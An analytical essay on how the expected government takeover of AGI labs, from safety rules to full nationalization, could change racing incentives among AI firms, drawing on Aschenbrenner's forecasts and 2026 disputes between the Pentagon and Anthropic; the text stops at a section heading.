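# Expected government takeover of AGI projects and its effect on racing between AI firms

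## The prize, the race and the forms a takeover could take

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of private companies, most of them American, are trying to build it. Some of the people who run, fund or study these companies expect a government to take control of any company that comes close. Even before any government acts, this expectation can affect how fast the companies work. Owners who expect the state to take much of their winnings may hurry less because they have less to gain. They may also hurry more, either to finish before the state steps in or to make their company the one it chooses to work with.

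*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses much the same standard. A lower standard suits the question of takeover better, because a government could find a model too important to leave in private hands long before it met that one.

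Frontier labs are the firms, or units of firms, that build the most capable AI models. jhallard, an engineer who used to work at one, counts three or four in the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI. By jhallard's account, investors value them at around 25 times their revenue although they are far from profitable, and they have promised to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars.

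### Why first place looks so valuable

Estimates of what AGI would be worth are huge and very rough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites an estimate of about $10 quadrillion for the present value of human-level AI. That figure covers the whole technology, and no lab could expect to collect all of it. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if several labs reached AGI at about the same time, competition would remove much of the profit. The largest reward would go to a lab that reached AGI first and stayed ahead.

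People who expect one lab to stay ahead give a commercial reason and a strategic one. The commercial reason is that being ahead helps a lab stay ahead. The best model attracts users, whose activity generates training data for the next one. Revenue raises the lab's valuation, which makes it easier to raise money for computing power and staff. A better coding model also speeds up the engineers who build its successor, which jhallard thinks is the most important effect. The strategic reason is that if AI systems could do AI research themselves, progress might accelerate sharply, and whoever controlled the first such system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

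Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first to reach AGI would gain such a complete advantage. The labs' record also gives some reason for doubt. According to jhallard, the top places on the leaderboards were changing hands within weeks or days in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small leads grow until nobody can catch up. The feedback may still strengthen as models do more of the work of building models. But the race depends on how much the labs think they would gain by winning.

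Racing means spending more, or taking less care, to reach a capability before rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, though they later reject that argument as a guide for nations. Two rivals who both hold back score 3 each, and two who both race score 2 each. If only one races, that one scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each rival therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up with 2 instead of 3. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in which labs sacrifice safety for the next product.

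*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a harsher model. If the winner takes everything, firms in the model invest and deploy as fast as they can, even when they expect a loss, because waiting would forfeit their chance at the reward. A large enough agreement to share the winnings removes that pressure. A takeover would also share the winnings, though by force, which is one reason to think the prospect of one might slow the labs down.

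### From safety rules to state ownership

A takeover is any act by which a state gains control of a lab's key decisions or of the income from its models, with or without ownership. Nationalization is a takeover in which the state becomes the owner. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme form of state control and expects Washington to increase its control in stages. Officials would first learn what the labs are doing, then gain a say in what they train and release, then tie them into military and intelligence work. They would seriously consider seizure only if all these steps failed, or after a crisis. Soft nationalization is control that a state gains step by step in this way, through contracts, orders, licences, security rules or minority shares. According to the same analysis, China's government has less need to seize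 labs because it can already steer private ones through procurement, registration rules and the allocation of computing power.

Safety and security rules are the weakest form of takeover. The lab's managers still choose what to build, and its owners keep the income, less the cost of compliance and delay. Many rules fall short of a takeover. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, and the head of President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton, has since talked of mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force has 120 days to report, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter under which it would consider a legal duty to disclose security breaches. Such a duty would give officials more information but no power to decide anything.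 Rules become a takeover when officials can stop a release. By June 2026 the US government had done something close to that by directing a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 over a suspected way around its safeguards. Anthropic disputed the need for the restriction, and The Cairo Review found no clear answer as to who had the authority.

Under a compulsory order, the state decides what the lab must do for it and the managers decide the rest. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require firms to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Owners receive payment for the contract and keep their other income. In February 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, though jhallard thinks it is unclear how the Act could have applied.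 Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Act also lets the president control the distribution of materials and services. A government that used this power to monopolise advanced computing could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project without owning any of the labs. It is disputed whether a president could do so in practice, especially without Congress or the courts.

A minority share gives the state part of the income, and the voting rights determine how much control comes with it. These can come apart. The US government holds a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions, while in the chipmaker Intel it has about 10% of the stock. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes that total from the Cato Institute, a think tank. The Intel stake was worth 36 billion dollars in April 2026, a paper gain of 27 billion, according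 to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. The proposals for AI labs vary just as much:

- Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours small, passive stakes that pay into a public fund, and mentions reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5%.
- Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, with the shares going to a fund that has votes and board seats, as Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes it. A stake of that size would bring control with it.

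A small stake may also grow. The Reuters columnist Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, wonders whether the state would increase its holdings over time to gain more control, and recalls Trump's remark that he "should have asked for more" of Intel. The forms of takeover can also overlap. According to the think tank American Action Forum, the administration has used the Defense Production Act, as well as subsidies and loans, to acquire shares.

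The state could instead make one lab its sole contractor for AGI, following the model of the defence industry. Shareholders would still own the lab and take the profits, but the government, as its main customer, would decide what it worked on, who could see the work and whose needs came first in a crisis. The Cairo Review describes this kind of arrangement as more likely than state ownership, though it refers to the leading labs as a group. Bostrom sketches a single "AGI Corp" that receives subsidies and tax breaks while regulation keeps advanced chips from its competitors. Its owners might well earn more than they would in open competition, and the owners of other labs much less.

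Labs might also merge, willingly or under pressure. In Bostrom's sketch, the favoured firm buys its rivals and the US government agrees not to enforce antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* reports that labs already worry about antitrust scrutiny when they cooperate on safety, so a merger would be hard without some such waiver. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a national project that absorbs friendly projects and prevents unauthorised development, and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has forecast a government-led effort, which he calls The Project, for 2027 or 2028. The merged body's board would make the decisions, subject to whatever supervision the state had demanded. Each lab's owners would presumably hold part of the whole, so the owners of a second-place lab would share in the income from the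 leader's model.

Under full ownership the state makes all the decisions and receives all the income, and the former owners get only the compensation it pays them. The case for this can also rest on a lab's failure. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* recommends it for labs that investors have abandoned, so that their models would respond to the public instead of private shareholders. Fortune (2026) criticizes the purchase of smaller stakes in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout, and the criticism applies to full ownership too. Taking over a failing lab takes little from its owners, so only the prospect of losing a successful lab could weaken their wish to win the race.

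### What owners expect to keep

The argument is easier to follow with a few symbols. The prize, W, is what the owners of the first firm to reach AGI would gain if no state intervened. Each other firm's gain is L, and the gap between first and second is W − L. The probability of a takeover is q. The compensation share, c, is the fraction of the prize that owners would still receive after a takeover, whether as cash or as shares that they keep. With probability 1 − q the winner's owners keep all of W, and with probability q they receive cW. On average they get

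(1 − q)W + qcW = W × [1 − q(1 − c)]

and the expression in square brackets is the retained share, the fraction of the prize that owners expect to keep. Suppose they think a takeover as likely as not (q = 0.5) and expect to receive 40% of the prize if it happens (c = 0.4). The retained share is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, so they expect to keep 70% of the prize.

We therefore learn very little from the probability of a takeover alone. If the state took 5% of a lab's shares without compensation, c would be 0.95, and owners certain of this would still expect to keep 95% of the prize. The Sanders tax would put c at about 0.5. An executive who calls a government role inevitable may expect a negligible loss or one large enough to change all the company's plans. If owners foresee several possible forms of takeover, c is the average across them, weighted by how likely each is.

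The formula also treats W as fixed, which is a simplification. jhallard expects coercion to drive out key researchers and slow a lab until its models are no longer among the best, which would shrink the prize. But a state could also enlarge the prize by holding back the lab's rivals.

### Four questions about the race

What the prospect of a takeover does to racing turns on four questions.

- How much would the owners receive? A payment close to the full value of the prize leaves the financial reason to win almost intact, and a token payment removes most of it.
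- When would the state act? The trigger, meaning the event that brings the state in, might be a capability level, an incident, a date or a change in politics. The Cairo Review's list includes a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold and a Chinese breakthrough. A lab has some power over the timing of the first and almost none over the second.
- How would the state treat the leader compared with the rest? If it took only from the winner, the gap W − L would narrow. A merger would narrow it as well, by raising L. An exclusive contract for the winner would widen it.
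- Do the firms want money or influence? OpenAI began as a non-profit, and jhallard says that a surprising share of the core researchers at frontier labs already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Bostrom expects the shareholders of an AGI company to care about its effects on the world as well as its profits. For people like these, even a takeover at full price (c = 1) could remove what they were racing for.

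### Why belief is enough

The q in the formula is a belief held by owners, managers and investors, who have to decide how much to spend and how much care to take before anyone knows what a government will do. A lab that slowed down in 2026 because it feared a seizure in 2028 would still have slowed down if no seizure came. RAND, an American research institute, also bases its model of the race between nations on beliefs, with each side weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks.

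Technology executives differ widely on how likely a takeover is. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, warned other executives in June 2026 that those who want to nationalize the labs had momentum, Fortune reported. A few months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he had long thought a government project might be a better way to build AGI, but that it did not "seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

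Investors' beliefs also matter, because the labs depend on money they have yet to raise. In a hypothetical scenario described by jhallard, a public fight with the government scares investors, the lab's valuation drops, and it struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered, all before the government has seized any chips. Intel's shares, by contrast, rose about fivefold in the months after the government took its stake, as Dolan notes. The comparison is loose because Intel got public money in exchange, but it suggests that government involvement does not always scare investors.

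Governments can also try to change the belief directly. Bostrom wants American leaders to pledge, when an AGI company is founded and periodically afterwards, that they will not nationalize it or tax it punitively. He would prefer to put the promise in laws and treaties but thinks an informal one is better than nothing. An informal pledge would not change the government's legal powers, but if owners believed it, their q would fall and they would expect to keep a larger share of the prize.

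## The argument that the state will step in before a firm reaches AGI

The best-known argument that a takeover is coming is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. One essay, *IV. The Project*, gives his reasons for forecasting a government-led effort. People in Silicon Valley had talked about a "Manhattan Project" for AI for years, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits his essays with bringing the idea into the mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended such a project.

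Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive. He calls himself a believer in the private sector and says he wishes things were otherwise. His confidence varies. In the essay he calls the project inevitable, but in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he called it "reasonably likely" and described his story as the most probable version of the decade, while allowing that it could be wrong in many ways. The essay's claim would put q, the probability of a takeover, close to 1, whereas "reasonably likely" could mean a value not far above one half.

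### Why he thinks the state would have to act

The argument starts from military power. Aschenbrenner is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He expects it to follow AGI quickly because AGI systems could do AI research themselves, causing a burst of progress he calls the intelligence explosion. A state with superintelligence could design new weapons and hack an opponent's defences. He thinks the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. If so, AGI is more like nuclear weapons than the internet, and no government would leave its development to a start-up.

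The rest of the case depends heavily on this step. If AGI were useful mainly in offices and laboratories, officials might still want strict rules and better security, but they would have much less reason to merge the AI labs.

Aschenbrenner also doubts that a private company could protect its models once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Protecting it would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, secure rooms built for classified material, and physical protection for data centres. He thinks security alone is enough to require a government project, and that proof of Chinese infiltration could well help to trigger one. *America's Superintelligence Project* already describes every frontier lab as "almost certainly" penetrated.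 Outsiders can't easily check this, but if it is true, only public proof is missing for this trigger.

Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving such power with a chief executive. He thinks the head of a lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. American courts, laws and military norms have restrained the government's use of force for over two centuries, he argues, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". Patel replied that the same capabilities would let a president seize power, and that he would not obviously trust the president more than the executives. This is a serious objection to whether a takeover would be wise, but it does less to show that one won't happen, because the officials making the decision would presumably trust themselves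 with that power.

The last part of the argument is that a government project would be safer. Labs are start-ups with commercial incentives, and competition could push all of them through the intelligence explosion without stopping. A government project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to be cautious, for instance by delaying a training run for a few months. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a period when the facts change every week. He isn't confident that a government would handle it well either, but he is confident that the alternative is worse. So he expects The Project to end the race between American firms, while the race with China goes on.

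### Late, then all at once

Aschenbrenner expects a disorderly process, like the response to Covid in early 2020. He saw the virus spreading exponentially while officials were still dismissing it, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He thinks a frightening AI demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, will similarly turn vague concern into a consensus.

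His other precedent is the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, which achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. The British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

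Both cases are good evidence that a government can move very fast after a long period of neglect, but weaker evidence that it would take control of successful companies. No firm was selling atomic bombs in 1941, so the Manhattan Project did not have to absorb leading bomb-makers or deal with their shareholders. In 2020 Congress mostly spent money. Patel pointed out that private companies led the one part of the Covid response he thought had worked, the vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed. Aschenbrenner agreed that The Project would look closer to Warp Speed, and added that the government had also made large commitments to buy vaccines in advance. Companies lose little from government involvement that guarantees them a buyer.

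The need for funding is also a weaker reason for state involvement than it was in the 1940s. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. It notes that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private data-centre venture. Aschenbrenner concedes that companies might manage even a trillion-dollar computing cluster alone, but he thinks they would need the government's help to build it quickly.

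### What the forecast implies for owners

Aschenbrenner does not work out what this would mean for the labs' shareholders, but his account suggests that they would keep a good deal. He thinks literal nationalization is possible but expects a smoother arrangement, such as a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud-computing companies and the government. Its relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). He acknowledges that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one.

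When Patel questioned him, he added that the same companies would do the work, either under government contract or under Defense Production Act orders that gave the government all their computing power. Once the danger had passed, Google, Microsoft and the AI labs would be free to sell civilian products, just as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. The government would keep the military uses.

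Owners keep their shares in this version, but waiting for income could still cost them a lot. Suppose the government postpones all commercial income by five years and pays nothing in the meantime. If investors discount future income at 15% a year, the prize is worth 1/1.15⁵, or about half, of its original value. The compensation share c would then be about 0.5, as it would under Senator Sanders's 50% tax. Contract payments during the wait would raise c. Patel noted that civilian nuclear power arrived about a decade after the bomb, and Aschenbrenner replied that everything took longer then.

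Patel also doubted whether much of a market would be left. Companies that came out of the project with robot factories and technology decades ahead of everyone else's might have little reason to trade with people outside it. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know how economic distribution would work and that it would be "rough". The size of the owners' reward is therefore almost completely uncertain. They might hold shares in the most valuable enterprise in history, or a government might decide that no private group should hold them.

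The merger may affect racing more than the delay does. If the leading lab would gain 100 when left alone and each of two rivals would gain 10, the gap between first and second is 90. If the three instead merged into a venture worth 100, with half the shares going to the leader and a quarter to each rival, the leader would get 50 and each rival 25. The gap would shrink to 25, even though the state had taken nothing. A lab that expected this would still strongly want to join the merger, but it would gain less by finishing first. How much less depends on how the partners divide the shares, which Aschenbrenner does not discuss.

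The argument also depends on when the state will act, which Aschenbrenner treats as the open question. He admits that officials might not realize what is happening until the intelligence explosion has begun, and he told Patel that he expects the response to come "kind of late". His timetable puts The Project before superintelligence, but he leaves room for a firm to reach AGI first and collect some of the prize before the state intervenes.

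### Control in small steps

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) agrees that national security will draw the US government in, but doubts that the government will merge the labs. American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and a merger would remove the competitors. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and their AI labs are so closely tied to their other businesses that separating them would bring fierce legal and political resistance. Above all, the government could probably get what it wants more easily by other means. Cheng and Katzke therefore expect it to increase its control in stages, much as The Cairo Review predicts.

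They disagree with Aschenbrenner less than they suggest, since his preferred version is also a partnership with private firms. They differ mainly on whether the labs would merge. If the labs stay separate, they keep competing, and most of the advantage of finishing first rather than second remains.

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of measures, which would affect owners very differently. Resident inspectors, security clearances and government seats on the board would leave the income with shareholders. A cap on investors' returns or a windfall tax would take income but leave managers in charge. Either would fall mostly on the winner, because a lab in second place might never earn enough to reach the threshold. A fairly modest cap or tax could therefore reduce the incentive to be first more than a much more intrusive security regime.

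Some of these measures are too weak to count as a takeover. One reader objected that ordinary contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly amount to even soft nationalization, and a reply posted for the project agreed about many of the individual measures. Estimates of q will differ greatly depending on which measures people count as a takeover.

Cheng and Katzke's three scenarios also show that different events could trigger state intervention. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers, and Washington responds with travel restrictions and permanent liaison officers in the labs. In the second, set in 2029, a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons leads to government board seats and compulsory military work. The state buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, and that company is a biotech start-up whose AI can design targeted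 viruses. Cheng and Katzke offer these as illustrations and don't claim that any of them is likely. A lab's progress towards AGI doesn't trigger any of the three interventions, so racing faster or slower would not obviously change when the state steps in.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that the government might take control without any formal act. In its scenario, a couple of officials would visit each leading lab and ask, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. Mentioning export laws would be enough to secure cooperation, and the officials could ask for more as AGI came closer. The legal part of this argument is thinly supported, since the author has no legal training and relied partly on answers from AI chatbots. The general point is more persuasive, because a lab that depends on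 government goodwill for power, permits, chips and contracts may give way long before a court has to decide anything.

The same post reviews how well states have controlled technologies they considered dangerous. The US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, had moderate success with missiles, and failed with cryptography. AI shares something with each. Training the largest models takes huge facilities that are hard to hide, but the software can leak. This is a reason to distinguish the chance that the state gains control of the leading American labs from the chance that it gains control of AGI.

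### What a seizure would capture

jhallard argues that a government takeover might destroy most of what makes a lab worth taking. The government can seize chips, buildings and weights. A steel mill would still make steel under new management, but there is no settled recipe for building a better model, and only a few researchers know how to try. California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining competitors. jhallard also points out that Meta hired leading people from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up by early 2026.

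The investor panic in his hypothetical scenario comes at the end of a longer dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War:

1. The department forces access to an existing model. Within a few months competitors have released better ones.
2. It demands the latest model, and finds that the model refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of how Anthropic trained it.
3. It compels Anthropic to retrain the model. The work takes twice as long as usual, as staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves.
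4. Three or four key people leave within a month, probably alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems behave as intended). The reorganization that follows slows the rest of the company.
5. Once investors take fright, the government has to guarantee the lab's debts. It gets board seats in return, but by then the lab has fallen behind.

The scenario assumes that the staff object to the government's aims, while Aschenbrenner expects the opposite. He concedes that researchers would not join a government project today, but thinks many, like physicists in the 1940s, would do so if told plainly that the country's future depended on their work. His plan also requires them to accept "reduced freedom to leave", probably the condition most likely to make people with tens of millions of dollars resign before it takes effect.

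He and Patel also disagreed about whether a merged lab could work. Patel asked who would make the decisions when three teams with different methods had to share one training run. Aschenbrenner answered that Google had merged its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, and that the process was somewhat messy but the results were good. Patel replied that those groups already belonged to the same company and merged at a much earlier stage. That seems right to me, but it shows only that a merger between AI firms would be slower and harder.

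The objection also weakens as AGI gets closer. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its own research, and jhallard warns that this will erode the staff's bargaining power. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research operation looks more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to deal with. On this account, a patient government would wait, and the risk of a takeover would be highest just before a firm reached AGI. An impatient government would lose time, and jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at only about seven months in early 2026.

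### Doubts about the forecast

Legal obstacles may matter less than they seem to. Patel recalled asking people who worked on AI policy in Washington how likely nationalization was. They said it would be very hard because of procedural limits on what the state could take. When he asked about superintelligence, they conceded that the government probably would nationalize that. This is an anecdote about a few unnamed people, but it illustrates the main disagreement. People tend to find a takeover far-fetched if they expect AI to remain an ordinary industry, and almost inevitable if they expect superintelligence.

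Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argues against the expectation of AGI by 2027. He says Aschenbrenner takes it on faith that models can reason, that training data will not run short and that researchers will stop models from making things up. He also notes that surveyed AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own only by 2060. As a sign that models could not reason, he cited a best score of 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which humans averaged 84%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. Puzzle scores are weaker evidence on his concern about reliability.

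If AGI arrives later, a takeover would not necessarily be less likely, because officials would have longer to notice what was happening and build up controls. But a crash programme would be harder to justify, and Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might be enough if AI develops slowly. Slow progress therefore favours Cheng and Katzke's account over his.

Kannegieter also questions whether the forecast is neutral. He warns that leaders who believe a decisive race will end within three years could justify almost anything, including nationalizing the labs. An influential prediction of a takeover may therefore help bring one about. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in people taking his views on AI seriously. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, describes his $1.5 billion hedge fund and his influence in Washington.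 According to Fortune (2026), the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell company, and it had also bought into owners of computing capacity. Such companies could profit whether private labs or the government built AGI. Readers can infer little from these holdings, though, because the filings leave out short positions and foreign investments, and the two best-known independent labs had no listed shares.

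Adam Thierer objects to the policy itself. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that state ownership and softer arrangements such as equity stakes rest on the same premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He says officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and innovation would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. If enough politicians agree, q will be lower. But Thierer also observes that calls for state control come from progressives, populists, national security hawks and some AI companies, a wider coalition than most industrial policies have.

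### The dates so far

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, The Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, the intelligence explosion to be in progress by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. In autumn 2026 the leading American labs were still separate, competing and privately owned. There had been a public fight over military use, talk of federal stakes and a voluntary accord, but the labs had not merged or moved to a secure site. So far this looks more like the gradual accumulation of controls that Cheng and Katzke describe than like The Project.

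One event resembled the kind of alarming demonstration he thought would come first. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. It gave access to selected partners and offered to help the government defend against such models. The Cairo Review argues that the company thereby conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. However, the immediate result was restricted access and closer cooperation, and Anthropic remained in charge of its model.

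None of this refutes Aschenbrenner. His window runs to the end of 2028, and he predicted that the government would seem inactive until shortly before it acted. A lab's owners can therefore learn very little about whether he is right from a year without government action.

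## What executives and governments said and did in 2025 and 2026

Events in 2025 and 2026 are evidence of what a government takeover might look like. The US government punished Anthropic for restrictions it put in a military contract, and later made it withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks. Officials also talked with OpenAI about taking a stake in the company. Executives began to discuss nationalization openly.

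### What the executives said

Remarks about nationalization can be forecasts, warnings or political arguments. Only forecasts are direct evidence of how likely a takeover is, and most of the best-known remarks are not forecasts.

Sam Altman of OpenAI came closest to a forecast, around the start of March 2026, during the Pentagon's open dispute with Anthropic. Futurism summarised him as expecting the threat of nationalization in the long term, but the words it quoted were weaker than that. He doubted that a takeover was likely on the current course and said "I obviously don't know". His remark in favour of a government project was about whether one would be desirable, not whether one was likely. Casey Newton, a host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, thought that Altman did not want nationalization, at least for now, and that a deal between OpenAI and the government might relieve the pressure on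 the whole industry. If Newton was right, Altman had a reason to play down the risk of a takeover.

At a summit held by the investment firm a16z at about the same time, Alex Karp of Palantir warned that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also abandoned the armed forces, its technology would be nationalized. He used a slur for anyone who doubted it. Elon Musk replied "Good point" on social media, which adds little to Karp's conditional warning. By June, Karp was closer to making a forecast, saying that the people who want to nationalize the labs had momentum.

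Karp's warning implies that the probability of a takeover depends on how the labs behave, especially towards the military, while Aschenbrenner thinks it depends mostly on how capable their models are. If Karp is right, a lab could lower the risk by helping the government more, without slowing down. His advice also suits his business, since Palantir sells software to the armed forces.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In early June he responded to Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake. According to LatestLY's *'AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality'*, Sacks understood the plan's appeal and partly blamed the labs' chief executives for it, because they had repeatedly predicted huge job losses, a prediction he doesn't believe. His main objection was that a government in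 control of AI would use it for censorship and surveillance. He also thought that companies and the government were already "sliding" towards a fusion that nationalization would speed up, but he did not estimate how likely nationalization was.

None of the four estimated the probability of a takeover. Their remarks show that the idea is familiar at the top of the industry, but not that most executives expect it to happen. Only a few people spoke, several of them during a public fight, and all had an interest in the outcome. Kevin Roose, Newton's co-host, said that people he considers serious had been talking about nationalization for years, and worried that the fight over Anthropic was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

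### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose.

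In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons for its two exceptions to military use of its models (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, but thought today's models were too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not held up the military's use of its models.

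Amodei told CBS News that the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. He said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He considered the threats contradictory, because the label would mean Claude endangered national security, while using the Act would mean Claude was essential to it. The Pentagon said it had agreed to the two restrictions in principle and wanted a deal. In their *Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Democratic senators Warren and Kim objected to the threat to use the Act, arguing that Congress passed it so that the country could respond to emergencies and protect its security.

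An order under the Act would have been a limited takeover, since officials would have decided what Claude would and would not do. The government chose the label instead:

- On 27 February, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work.
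- On 5 March, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, announced that Anthropic would sue. He argued that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers could carry on as before.
- On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of two parallel designations.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one.

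The courts disagreed partly because Hegseth had used two different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Judge Rita Lin found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. She also ruled that the designation violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because officials had wanted to make a public example of the company. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

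The court's reasoning could affect other labs. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with its government model after delivery, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every frontier lab trains its own models, and most presumably update them. The ruling doesn't make them all supply chain risks, since Hegseth also had to find a threat to national security, but it gives officials a powerful threat to use against any lab that sells to the government on its own terms.

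The dispute continued into late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

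None of this was a takeover, since Anthropic kept control of its models and its income from other customers. But the cost seems to have been much larger than the lost contract. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports Anthropic's claim that its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic made that estimate while it was suing, so it may be high. Still, a government can do far more damage by barring its contractors from using a product than by no longer buying it.

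The Pentagon also seems to have found Claude hard to give up. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" for the whole government. When officials dislike a company but want its technology, a takeover might appeal to them more than a ban, although in this case they chose the ban.

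### The order to suspend Fable 5

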